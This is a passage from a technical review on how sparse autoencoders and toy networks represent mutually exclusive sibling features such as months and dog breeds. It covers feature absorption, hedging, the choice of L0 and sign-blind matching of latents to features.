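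Siblings may not need to appear in the same passages. Karkada and colleagues studied word embeddings, which give each word one vector based on how often it occurs near other words. They removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings (the analysis left out "May", which is ambiguous).

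The order survives because many other words are seasonal. For instance, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Co-occurrences among the months are only 144 entries in a table of 625 million, and removing them barely affects a pattern that many other words share. Occurring with similar words can therefore give siblings a structured geometry even if the siblings never appear together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this kind of analysis from months to other symmetrical families, such as major and minor chords.

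### Circles that come from the task

Some circles appear without any correlations in the data. To explain them, Prieto and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of features. A *presence-coding* feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a passage contains "January". A *value-coding* feature is a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a latitude. Presence-coding features form a circle only if they are correlated and the network is short of dimensions, but value-coding features can form one without either condition, because any network that represents the sine and cosine of an angle has a circle in its activations.

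Two experiments support the distinction. In the first, a network learned to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, with sums that wrap around like hours on a clock. In the second, a network learned the compass direction from one US city to another among the 1,000 most populous. Each pair occurred only once, so no two numbers or cities were correlated.

Circles still appeared in the number vectors, and the city vectors contained a map. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities recovered the coordinates of others with an average R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of the vectors to see which ones the networks relied on:

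| What remains of the vectors | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions but carried most of what the networks needed.

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds apart by checking whether an arrangement matches how often the items occur together. This test works for the numbers and cities but is inconclusive for months in a language model. Neighbouring months occur together more often and are also neighbours in calculations such as "five months after November", so both explanations predict the same circle.

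If the months are presence-coding features, an autoencoder's twelve month latents could match twelve features of the network. If the network instead represents the position in the year as two numbers, the latents would mark twelve points on a curve, and the cosines between them would reflect the spacing of those points.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

If correlations determine the geometry, networks trained from different random starting points should arrive at similar arrangements. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* with an artificial classification task. The input contains several numbers for each of *k* classes. The network compresses this input to *m* dimensions and must identify the class whose numbers have the largest sum.

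The experiment had three conditions. In the uncorrelated condition, all the inputs were independent. In the paired condition, each input of one class became active together with an input of a partner class. In the global condition, the classes formed a cycle, and neighbours in the cycle were often active together. For each condition, Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks and listed the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each. They then calculated the correlation between these lists for all 45 pairs of networks:

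| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The measure depends on the position of each class, so two networks that both arrange six classes in a hexagon can get a low score if the order differs. The low scores for uncorrelated inputs therefore don't imply irregular shapes. The high scores in the global condition show that correlations can largely determine which classes are close together and which are far apart.

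In the paired condition, however, the correlated partners became perpendicular. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to the network avoiding interference between features that are often active together. The task may explain why correlation led to positive cosines in the word clusters but not here. A network that reconstructs which words are present can use one word as evidence for its companions, but a shared direction makes it harder to determine which of two active classes has the larger sum.

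Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. Each image has exactly one label, so the classes are mutually exclusive siblings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the agreement between vision transformers was 0.99 with two dimensions and 0.80 with ten. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to be closer together.

With ten dimensions, the average absolute cosine was 0.12, close to the 0.11 of a regular simplex with ten corners and well below the 0.26 expected of random directions. The classes may therefore have been close to a simplex, with small deviations that recurred across networks. With 100 classes in 100 dimensions, the average was 0.06, about six times the simplex value.

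Classes seem to get similar directions when the network confuses them. Stevinson and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a model that had already been trained on 14 million other images and classified almost perfectly. The class directions were then roughly evenly spaced, and their order varied at random between training runs. Exclusive siblings can therefore end up close together if the network confuses them, even though they never co-occur.

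### Shallow networks and tied weights

In their main experiments, Prieto and colleagues use a network with a single compressed layer, in which each word has one fixed direction regardless of context. They also trained a two-layer transformer on the same text and again found semantic clusters and a circle of months. However, this transformer was still trained to predict word presence, specifically which words had appeared so far at each position, so the result doesn't show that ordinary next-word prediction would produce the same geometry.

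Tied weights are a further restriction, since they force the network to write and read each word along the same direction. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, studied the effect of relaxing it, although in sparse autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. Suppose that two latents have directions of length 1 with a cosine of ρ, and that they are active with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$. If the reconstruction is exact, a tied encoder without a bias reads the first latent as

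$$z_1 + \rho z_2$$

which is correct only when ρ is zero. In autoencoders of this kind, latents that were often and strongly active together did tend to have cosines near zero or slightly negative. More of these pairs had positive cosines when the autoencoder had a bias, when the lengths of the encoder directions could vary, or when the encoder had directions of its own.

The word network of Prieto and colleagues already has a bias and directions of any length. If the results carry over, untying its weights would probably allow more positive cosines between words that occur together. Latents that are never active together don't interfere with each other in this way, so this mechanism does not determine the cosine between mutually exclusive siblings. Consistent with this, Costa and Tolooshams found that the overall overlap between decoder directions grew during training, while the overlap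 weighted by joint activity fell from its peak.

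## What an optimal sparse dictionary does with exclusive siblings

The toy networks gave sibling features negative, near-zero or positive cosines, depending on the data, the task and the number of dimensions. An autoencoder trained on such a network might reproduce these cosines, or its sparsity penalty might change them. Dorrell derives a condition that every optimal sparse dictionary must meet, whatever the data.

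### A condition on directions and activity

Dorrell keeps the loss from the first section, reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, but removes the encoder. Each input gets the nonnegative activations that minimize the loss. The condition applies to local optima, meaning dictionaries that no small change can improve.

Take one latent *i*. For every input on which latent *i* is off, list the activations of all the latents, divide each by that latent's average $\bar f_j$ over the whole dataset, and subtract 1. A latent that is off then has the value −1, and a rare latent that is on has a large positive value. The cosines between latent *i* and all the latents, with their signs reversed, must lie in the convex hull of these lists, which is the set of all their weighted averages:

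$$\big(-\cos\theta_{i1},\dots,-\cos\theta_{in}\big)\;\in\;\mathrm{conv}\left\{\Big(\tfrac{f_1(x)}{\bar f_1}-1,\;\dots,\;\tfrac{f_n(x)}{\bar f_n}-1\Big)\;:\;f_i(x)=0\right\}$$

The case of two latents shows where this comes from. Suppose that latents 1 and 2 reconstruct the data exactly. Now move a little of latent 1's work to latent 2, by replacing $f_1$ with $f_1-\varepsilon f_2$ and $d_2$ with $d_2+\varepsilon d_1$. The reconstruction stays the same, because the two changes cancel. But $f_1$ would become negative on inputs where latent 1 is off and latent 2 is on. To prevent this, raise $f_1$ on every input by $\varepsilon M$, where *M* is the largest value of $f_2$ while latent 1 is off, and let the decoder's bias cancel the increase. Counting each activation times the length of its decoder direction, the average penalty changes by

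$$\varepsilon\big(M-\bar f_2+\bar f_2\cos\theta\big)$$

The first term is the cost of raising $f_1$ everywhere. The second is the saving on latent 1, and the third is the cost of lengthening $d_2$. If the total is negative, the dictionary wasn't optimal. Moving work in the opposite direction gives a second inequality, and together they require

$$\min_{f_1=0}\frac{f_2}{\bar f_2}\;\le\;1-\cos\theta\;\le\;\max_{f_1=0}\frac{f_2}{\bar f_2}$$

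The same must hold with the two latents swapped. For latents that are either on or off, some typical cases are:

| Activity of the two latents | Values of $f_2/\bar f_2$ while latent 1 is off | Cosines that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each on for 5% of inputs | 0 and 20 | All |
| Exclusive, each on for 5% | 0 and 20 | All |
| Exclusive, each on for 50%, so one is always on | 2 | Only −1 |
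| Latent 2 on only when latent 1 is on | 0 | Only 1 |

Rare exclusive latents are no more restricted than rare independent ones. The condition is restrictive only when a family is active most of the time, or when one latent is active only on inputs where another is also active.

### Exclusive siblings can keep the network's cosines

With more than two siblings, the condition is stricter than a series of tests on pairs, because the weights in the average have to add up to 1 and each input has at most one active sibling. Suppose that sibling *j* is active on a fraction $q_j$ of inputs, always with the same strength, and that some inputs have no active sibling. Dorrell shows that one latent per sibling passes exactly when, for every sibling *k*,

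$$\sum_{j\ne k} q_j\,(1-\cos\theta_{kj})\le 1$$

Positive cosines always help because they make the sum smaller. The hardest case is a sibling that points away from all the others, where every term is $2q_j$. Even this sibling meets the condition if the others are together active on at most half of the inputs. Twelve equally common siblings therefore meet it at any cosines if the family is active on no more than about 55% of inputs. Month names make up a far smaller share of ordinary text.

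A dictionary can have any set of cosines that passes this test, but the test doesn't explain why it has a particular set. Dorrell shows that, as the penalty approaches zero, the decoder directions of a dictionary with one latent per sibling approach the directions along which the network stores those siblings. A finite penalty distorts these directions slightly. Siblings that the network stores in perpendicular directions get slightly negative cosines, because the decoder's bias moves a little towards them. If each sibling is active on one input in a thousand and the penalty shrinks their activations by 10%, the cosine would be about −0.0002.

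This condition is necessary for a dictionary to be optimal, but not sufficient. In Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries, the best dictionary at a small penalty needs only one latent for each ray that runs from the decoder's bias to the data. The bias sits at the data's geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. If the data contain a single family that is off more than half of the time, the median is the "off" point and the rays are the siblings' directions. Real activation vectors contain many other features, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it does show that sparsity alone doesn't make exclusive siblings repel or attract each other.

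If a family is always active, the inequality becomes an equality, and the decoder directions, weighted by how common each sibling is, must sum to zero. Equally common siblings then have an average cosine of exactly −1/(*K*−1), regardless of the network's own geometry, because the bias absorbs their shared component. Two such siblings must point in opposite directions, and three must point 120° apart. An autoencoder trained only on text about dogs could therefore show negative cosines between breeds that would not appear in one trained on general text.

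### Why parent latents go silent

Siblings usually have a parent, and the last row of the table rules out the most natural way to represent one. Let latent 1 be "dog" and latent 2 be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so *M* is zero and moving work from the parent to the child changes the average penalty by

$$-\varepsilon\,\bar f_2\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

This lowers the loss whenever the cosine is below 1. A dictionary in which "labrador" is active only when "dog" is also active is therefore never optimal, even if the network stores the two along perpendicular directions.

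Replacing two latents with one reduces the penalty because of the triangle inequality. If a "dog" vector and a "labrador" vector have length 1 and are perpendicular, representing their sum with two latents gives a penalty of 2, while using one latent that points along the sum gives 1.41. In a wide enough dictionary, the same argument applies to any two latents with different directions that are active together, so the best dictionary has at most one active latent per input. All its latents would then be mutually exclusive, including those for concepts that occur together in the text.

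Dorrell describes two ways to resolve the instability. In splitting, a latent for each breed replaces the "dog" latent. In absorption, the "dog" latent remains but activates only for dogs whose breed has no latent. Dorrell treats absorption as another case of splitting, with "none of the other breeds" as one of the categories. Both replace a parent and its children with mutually exclusive latents.

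Splitting and absorption can lead to different cosines. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models splitting as children dividing up the parent's inputs while all keeping its decoder direction, so every sibling cosine is 1. In its model of absorption, a general and a specific feature have perpendicular directions, and a single latent with a combined direction replaces both on the inputs where they overlap.

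*A is for Absorption* (2024), which introduced the term, proves in a simple model that absorption lowers the loss. It considers dictionaries in which a child feature with direction *r* has decoder direction *r* + δ*p*, and its parent with direction *p* has encoder direction *p* − δ*r*. When both features are active with strength 1, the parent latent's activation is 1 − δ, the child latent supplies the missing δ*p*, and the reconstruction is still exact. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only dictionaries that differ in δ, with perpendicular features and no biases. It doesn't show that the best dictionary overall absorbs. Dorrell's condition partly fills this gap by ruling out nested latents at any cosine below 1, but it doesn't determine which replacement training will find.

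An ordinary encoder must also be able to produce the gap in the parent's activity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) proves that a single ReLU latent can pick out a set of inputs only if the set's convex hull does not touch that of the remaining inputs. In the simple model, an encoder direction of *p* − *r* separates the two sets. If the vectors for labradors lay in the middle of those for other dogs, no single latent could be active on the other dogs and silent on labradors.

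### How absorption brings siblings together

Absorption changes the cosines between siblings because each child takes over a copy of the same parent. In the first section's example, this raised the cosine between dog breeds from 0 to 0.5. With *p*, $r_i$ and α as in the shared-parent formula for toy networks, each fully absorbing child latent points along $p+\alpha r_i$. If the individual parts $r_i$ are perpendicular to one another instead of forming a simplex, the formula reduces to

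$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha^2}$$

This is 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.8 at α = 0.5. At α = 0 it is 1, as in the model of splitting.

Absorption can also be partial. With α = 1 and a fraction δ of the parent moved into each child latent, the cosines and the penalty on an input that contains a child are:

| Fraction absorbed, δ | Parent latent's activation | Cosine between siblings | Cosine between parent and child latents | Penalty |
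|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

Reconstruction is perfect and the network's directions are the same in every row, so the last row is optimal only because it has the lowest penalty. If the parent's strength varies between inputs, the exact trade has to stop earlier, because a child latent that adds a fixed amount of *p* would add too much when the parent is weak.

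*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the view that the training objective is responsible. In an ordinary autoencoder trained on a toy model with a known tree of features, the parent latent stopped firing when its children were active, and parent and child latents had similar decoder directions. Trained on the same data, a Matryoshka autoencoder, whose smaller groups of latents must also reconstruct the input by themselves, recovered the true directions with little overlap.

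In language models the effect may be much smaller than in the table. *A is for Absorption* studied latents for the first letter of a word, such as "starts with S". On some words the main latent did not activate, and a latent for that word carried the letter information instead. These absorbing latents had only a small positive cosine with the letter's direction, as estimated by a linear classifier, and the paper counted cosines as low as 0.025. If two siblings each have a cosine of *c* with the parent's direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine with each other is *c*². A cosine of 0.1 with the parent's direction would therefore add only 0.01 to the cosine between siblings, which would be hard to detect in a single pair.

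The rate of absorption also depends on the autoencoder. It was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Absorption occurred in TopK autoencoders too, where using one latent instead of two frees a place for another latent. The same siblings in the same network could therefore have different cosines in two dictionaries. Cosines could rise with width if more children absorb their parent and each takes over a noticeable share of it.

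### A check on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the condition on an existing L1 autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with OpenWebText. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of a sample of 65,024 tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs among them violated the two-latent condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, also with no violations. A partial search through sets of up to 100 latents found none either.

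This supports the theory less than one might expect from the number of pairs, because the two-latent condition depends on the maximum value of $f_2/\bar f_2$. When a latent that is active on 0.5% of tokens is on, its activation is typically 200 times its average over all tokens, while the condition never requires a ratio above 2. A pair therefore passes at any cosine if the child is active at 1% of its usual strength on a single token where the parent is off, so the test detects little besides strict nesting. Most sibling latents would also be too rare to be included, since few individual months or breeds account for 0.2% of tokens.

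The same test does fail on data unlike the training set, which shows that passing isn't automatic. Dorrell applied the layer-8 autoencoder to other layers of GPT-2 small without retraining it:

| Layer | Violating pairs | Share of variance the autoencoder misses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 146 | 77% |
| 6 | 22 | 47% |
| 7 | 0 | 30% |
| 8 (training layer) | 0 | 14% |
| 9 | 0 | 25% |
| 10 | 3 | 138% |

The autoencoder also passed on English Wikipedia, but it had violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In Python code, one latent was active on the spaces that indent lines, and another was active only when the first was. On OpenWebText, the first responded to stray spaces and the second to islands and beaches, and they were never active together. Their decoder directions are fixed, so the cosine between them is the same on both datasets, even though the latents are mutually exclusive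 on one and nested on the other. Any test of sibling geometry therefore needs to measure exclusion on text similar to the training data.

### When one parent latent would replace the siblings

In the cases so far, the child latents replace the parent. A dictionary could instead represent the whole family with a single parent latent and leave the differences between siblings as reconstruction error. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out when this gives a lower loss and calls it "parent absorption", although this is nearly the opposite of the absorption described above.

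Their data use the same vectors $u_i=p+\alpha r_i$, with perpendicular individual parts. When *k* children are active, the activation vector is the sum of their vectors:

$$x=k\,p+\alpha\sum_{i\ \mathrm{active}} r_i$$

The cost is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for every active latent, regardless of how strongly it is active. A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs *x* exactly and pays λ*k*. A dictionary with only the parent latent pays λ once and reconstructs *kp*. It misses all *k* individual parts, and since these are perpendicular with length α, the squared error is α²*k*. The parent latent is at least as cheap when α²*k* + λ ≤ λ*k*, so the threshold is

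$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

| Active children, *k* | Cost with child latents | Cost with the parent latent alone | Threshold for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ | α² + λ | None |
| 2 | 2λ | 2α² + λ | 2α² |
| 3 | 3λ | 3α² + λ | 1.5α² |
| 10 | 10λ | 10α² + λ | 1.11α² |

Mutually exclusive siblings always have *k* = 1. The parent latent then saves nothing, because either dictionary needs only one active latent, and it always adds an error of α². No penalty is high enough to make the parent alone cheaper than the children. (Above λ = 1 + α² it is cheaper still to leave every latent off.)

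A dictionary with separate latents for *p* and each $r_i$ would also reconstruct an exclusive child exactly, but with a sparsity penalty of 2λ instead of λ. Of these options, a dictionary with one latent per child, each including the parent's content, has the lowest loss, and its sibling latents have cosines of 1/(1 + α²). Exclusion therefore prevents siblings from merging into one latent but still favours positive cosines between them.

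The exclusive case applies the formula to a setting that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues did not set out to test. Their generator activates each child independently, with a probability of 0.3 in the main simulation, so several siblings are often active at once. For 30 combinations of family size and α², they calculated whether a parent latent or separate child latents gave the lower objective value, counting only samples with at least two active children. The switch to the parent latent came within about 5% of the predicted threshold. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that training finds the better dictionary. In the TopK autoencoders they trained, the switch came within one active latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the individual parts.

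The theorem also assumes that there are enough latents for all the children. In a narrower dictionary, some siblings have to share a latent. A sibling without its own latent adds an error of α² each time it appears, so leaving the rarest siblings to a common parent latent would add the least total error.

### The encoder direction of a child latent

An ideal dictionary doesn't need an encoder, but a real autoencoder has to compute its activations in one step. If a parent and child latent are active together and their decoder directions overlap, the child's encoder has to exclude the parent's contribution from the child's activation.

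Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, derive the consequence for a pair in which the child is active only when the parent is. They assume decoder directions of length 1 with a small cosine *c* between them, and look for the point where training no longer changes the encoders. The child's encoder direction is then approximately

$$e_{\rm child}\approx d_{\rm child}-c\,d_{\rm parent}$$

The dot product of the child's encoder direction with the parent's decoder direction is *c* − *c* = 0. The child's encoder therefore does not respond to the parent's direction, even though the child's decoder may have a component along it.

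Cao and colleagues also measured the cosine between parent and child decoder directions on GPT-2 small, for pairs where the child was never active without the parent. The average absolute cosine was 0.060 in an ordinary TopK autoencoder and 0.044 in their own design, which allows a child latent to be active only when its assigned parent is. Random directions in the same 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. However, these pairs aren't always a concept and its subtype. Cao and colleagues found that a latent active on a fifth of all tokens counts as the "parent" of many unrelated latents, and such pairs would lower the average.

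Dorrell's condition applies to dictionaries with an L1 penalty, which TopK training lacks, so strictly nested pairs in a TopK autoencoder don't necessarily contradict it. Cao and colleagues may also have included much rarer latents than Dorrell tested.

For siblings, the encoder result suggests a way to look for absorption. If the decoder directions are $p+\alpha r_i$ and the encoder directions have no component along *p*, the encoder directions point along the individual parts $r_i$. At α = 1, two siblings would then have a decoder cosine of 0.5 and an encoder cosine of 0. The base64 latents of Bricken and colleagues fit this pattern, with very similar decoder directions and encoder directions that tilted apart. *A is for Absorption* also suggests using the difference between encoder and decoder to detect absorption, but notes that this difference can have other causes. One alternative is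 that the network itself stores the siblings close together, in which case their encoders would have to tilt apart to distinguish them.

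## Sparse autoencoders trained on features whose geometry is known

To find out how training changes the geometry of a dictionary, researchers need activations whose true feature directions they know. They can take activations from a toy network and read the directions off its weights, or choose the directions themselves and add them up to make activations.

### Two exclusive pairs and their combinations

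An experiment from 2024 used the ReLU toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with four features and two dimensions. The features formed two pairs, $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $y_1$ with $y_2$, and every input contained exactly one feature from each pair, just as an object has one shape and one colour. The network stored the two features of each pair in opposite directions and put the two pairs on perpendicular axes. Each feature was active on half of the inputs. At that rate, the network would gain nothing from storing independent on/off features in opposite directions, so it probably did so here because the features in a pair never occurred together.

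The experimenters then trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the two-dimensional activations. Most latents ended up on the diagonals between the original directions, where each represents a combination such as $x_1$ with $y_1$. When the two active features always had equal values, only one of five runs recovered any of the original directions.

The L1 penalty favors a latent along the diagonal when two features are active together. Suppose $x_1$ is at (1, 0), $x_2$ at (−1, 0), $y_1$ at (0, 1) and $y_2$ at (0, −1). If $x_1$ and $y_1$ both have the value 1, the activation vector is (1, 1). Two latents along the original directions reproduce it with an L1 penalty of 2, while one latent along the diagonal reproduces it with a penalty of √2. The reduction is the same when a child latent absorbs its parent.

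If the two features take independent values *a* and *b*, most activations lie off the diagonals, and the dictionary of combinations has to use two latents as well. The two costs are then

$$a+b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}+\frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,\max(a,b)$$

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, these average 1 and 0.94. The advantage of the combinations shrinks from 29% to 6%, but the autoencoders learned them even more consistently in this condition.

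The experimenters also tried data in which some inputs contained only one active feature. A latent along the feature's own direction is cheaper for those inputs. If the network's directions stay the same, the average costs are:

| Share of inputs with one active feature | Cost with original directions | Cost with combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
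| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The experiments used shares of 0.50 and 0.75, where the training objective clearly favours the original directions over the combinations. Autoencoders found the original directions more often at these shares, but not reliably, so the remaining failures seem to come from training that got stuck.

Adding a penalty on the cosines between decoder directions did not help either. Such a penalty has the same value for both dictionaries, because the four combinations form a square, just as the four original directions do. In both cases, two pairs of latents have a cosine of −1 and the other four have a cosine of 0.

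The same ambiguity would mislead anyone who tried to identify siblings from cosines alone. In the learned dictionary, the latents that point in opposite directions represent combinations that differ in both attributes, such as $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$. Latents for combinations that differ only in the first attribute, such as $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_1)$, are perpendicular, although the network stores $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions.

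### Which directions the data single out

Commenters objected that the autoencoders' results were not errors. An autoencoder is trained only on points in a plane, without information about which axes the experimenters chose to call features. The objection is convincing when the two values are always equal, because every activation then lies on a diagonal and the combinations are the natural description of the data. The experimenters accepted this point.

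It is weaker when the values are independent. The activations then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes. The coordinates are statistically independent along those axes but not along the diagonals, so a method that finds independent components could recover the original features. An L1 penalty favours the diagonals instead, because they point to the corners of the square, where the longest activation vectors are.

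In both versions of the data, neither pair is ever off, whereas in ordinary text most families of concepts are absent from most tokens. When features are mostly off, many activations lie on or near a single feature's direction, and training with an L1 penalty can find that direction. The results therefore apply more to attributes that always have some value, such as grammatical number on noun tokens, than to months or dog breeds.

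### Too few active latents

Autoencoders without an L1 penalty can also mix features if they have too few active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active at a time. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs and L0 does not have to be a whole number.

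One feature was correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder recovered all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features moved away from their true directions and took on a component of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation. They took on no components of one another.

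A simplified case shows where the sign comes from. Suppose that features 0 and 1 are on/off features with perpendicular directions $w_0$ and $w_1$ of length 1. Feature 1 has a latent that is active exactly when the feature is, and feature 0 has no latent. The squared error is then lowest when the decoder direction of latent 1 is

$$d_1 = w_1 + \big[P(0\mid 1)-P(0\mid \text{not }1)\big]\,w_0$$

where $P(0\mid 1)$ is the probability that feature 0 is active when feature 1 is. The decoder's bias supplies the average amount of feature 0 on inputs without feature 1, and latent 1 corrects that amount when it is active. If the features are mutually exclusive, $P(0\mid 1)$ is zero, and the latent has to subtract what the bias added. The component along $w_0$ is then

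$$-\frac{p_0}{1-p_1}$$

with $p_0$ and $p_1$ the probabilities that each feature is active. Exclusion can therefore put negative components into decoder directions even when the network stores the features along perpendicular ones.

The size of this component depends on how common the missing feature is. For two mutually exclusive features, each active on 40% of inputs, it is −0.67. At 1% it is −0.01, and at 0.1% it is −0.001. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter", since the two rarely occur together. By this formula, that component would be small, with a magnitude close to the fraction of inputs that mention Harry Potter, unless the Harry Potter feature were much stronger when active.

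Negative components do not always produce negative cosines, either. If two latents each contain a component −*s* of the other's feature, their cosine is

$$-\frac{2s}{1+s^2}$$

which is about −0.20 for *s* = 0.1. But in the five-feature experiment, four latents shared a component of the same feature. If that component has size *s* in each, the cosine between any two of the four is

$$+\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}$$

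whether the component is positive or negative. Siblings that all avoid the same common feature would therefore move slightly closer together.

### Better reconstruction with the wrong directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the test with 50 features in 100 dimensions and random correlations. On average, 11 features were active at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the true directions. One with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

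The mixtures reduced the reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true directions. Choosing between autoencoders by reconstruction at a given L0 would therefore have favoured the wrong geometry. The mixtures were also hard to undo. When L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, whereas an autoencoder whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the correct directions.

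In this toy model, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using this average to choose L0 for language models. In autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average was lowest at roughly the L0 where small sets of latents were best at classifying text. For layer 12 of Gemma, they estimated the correct L0 to be about 200 to 250, and they found that most publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

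Low overall overlap is less informative about siblings. The true directions in the toy model are perpendicular, so any overlap between latents must be an error. In a language model, the directions for related concepts may have positive or negative cosines with each other, and a correct dictionary would then have to reproduce that overlap.

### Too few latents

The same kind of mixing can also happen because an autoencoder is too narrow to have a latent for every feature, as *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes. In one test, a second feature was active on 20% of inputs with the first feature and 10% of inputs without it. A narrow autoencoder mixed the two when its L1 coefficient was 0.001 but learned the first feature correctly at 0.1. An autoencoder with enough latents learned both features correctly despite the correlation.

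The stronger penalty helps with positively correlated features because a latent that contains some of the second feature also tends to fire when only the second feature is present, which raises L0. It does not help with exclusive features, because a negative component of the other feature makes the latent less likely to fire on that feature. It also does not help with a parent and child, because the child never appears without its parent. This fits an update to an earlier version of *Feature Hedging*, which reports that a high penalty can sometimes remove the mixing for positively correlated features but never for hierarchical or negatively correlated ones.

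Under a shared parent, hedging could affect siblings much more than their rarity suggests. Suppose that the activation for each dog breed is $p+r_i$, that all these directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and that the breeds are equally common. A parent latent is active on every dog, but *U* of the breeds have no latent of their own. The parent latent then does best to include the average of the missing breeds, and the latent for any other breed has to subtract that average:

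$$d_{\rm dog}=p+\frac1U\sum_{j\ \rm missing} r_j,\qquad d_i=r_i-\frac1U\sum_{j\ \rm missing} r_j$$

The parent latent now takes the place of the bias. The size of the components depends on how common a breed is among dogs, and the breed's rarity in text as a whole no longer keeps them small.

| Breeds without a latent, *U* | Cosine between two breed latents | Cosine between parent and breed latents |
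|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The cosines between breed latents are positive because the latents all subtract the same average, even though each contains negative components of its siblings. Absorption also raises the cosines between siblings, but it makes the cosine between parent and child positive, so the sign of the parent–child cosine could help distinguish absorption from this shared subtraction. This example applies mainly to TopK autoencoders, because an L1 penalty would not leave the parent latent active on every dog.

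### One latent matched to two opposite features

When the true feature directions are known, researchers usually count a feature as recovered if the cosine between its direction and some decoder direction is high enough. Many take the absolute value of the cosine, which treats a direction and its opposite as equally good matches. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether latents matched this way respond to their features.

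The activations came from a ReLU toy network that compressed 32 independent features to eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents and counted a feature as recovered if its best absolute cosine was at least 0.90. With four active latents per input, the autoencoder recovered all 22 features.

Two of the recoveries were false. The network had stored features 1 and 8 at a cosine of −0.9998, and features 0 and 5 at −0.9999. Both members of each pair matched the same latent, which was active for only one of them. Bal presented each feature alone in 500 inputs, switched off the matched latent, and divided the fall in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs:

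| Feature | Sign of cosine with matched latent | How often the latent was active | Ablation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Always | 535 |
| 8 | Negative (−0.9997) | Never | 0 |
| 0 | Positive | Always | 347 |
| 5 | Negative (−0.9998) | Never | 0 |

The zeros arise because the latents were already inactive, so switching them off changed nothing. Their decoder directions still affect the output when reversed. When Bal forced the two latents to negative values, which their encoders can never produce, the outputs for features 8 and 5 rose by 310 and 203 times the average change elsewhere.

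Sign-blind matching would be especially misleading for exclusive siblings. If two siblings that the network stores in opposite directions match the same latent, comparing their decoder directions compares that latent with itself. The cosine would be +1, although the cosine between the siblings' directions in the network is −1. Keeping the sign of each match and checking that the latent fires on its matched feature would prevent this.

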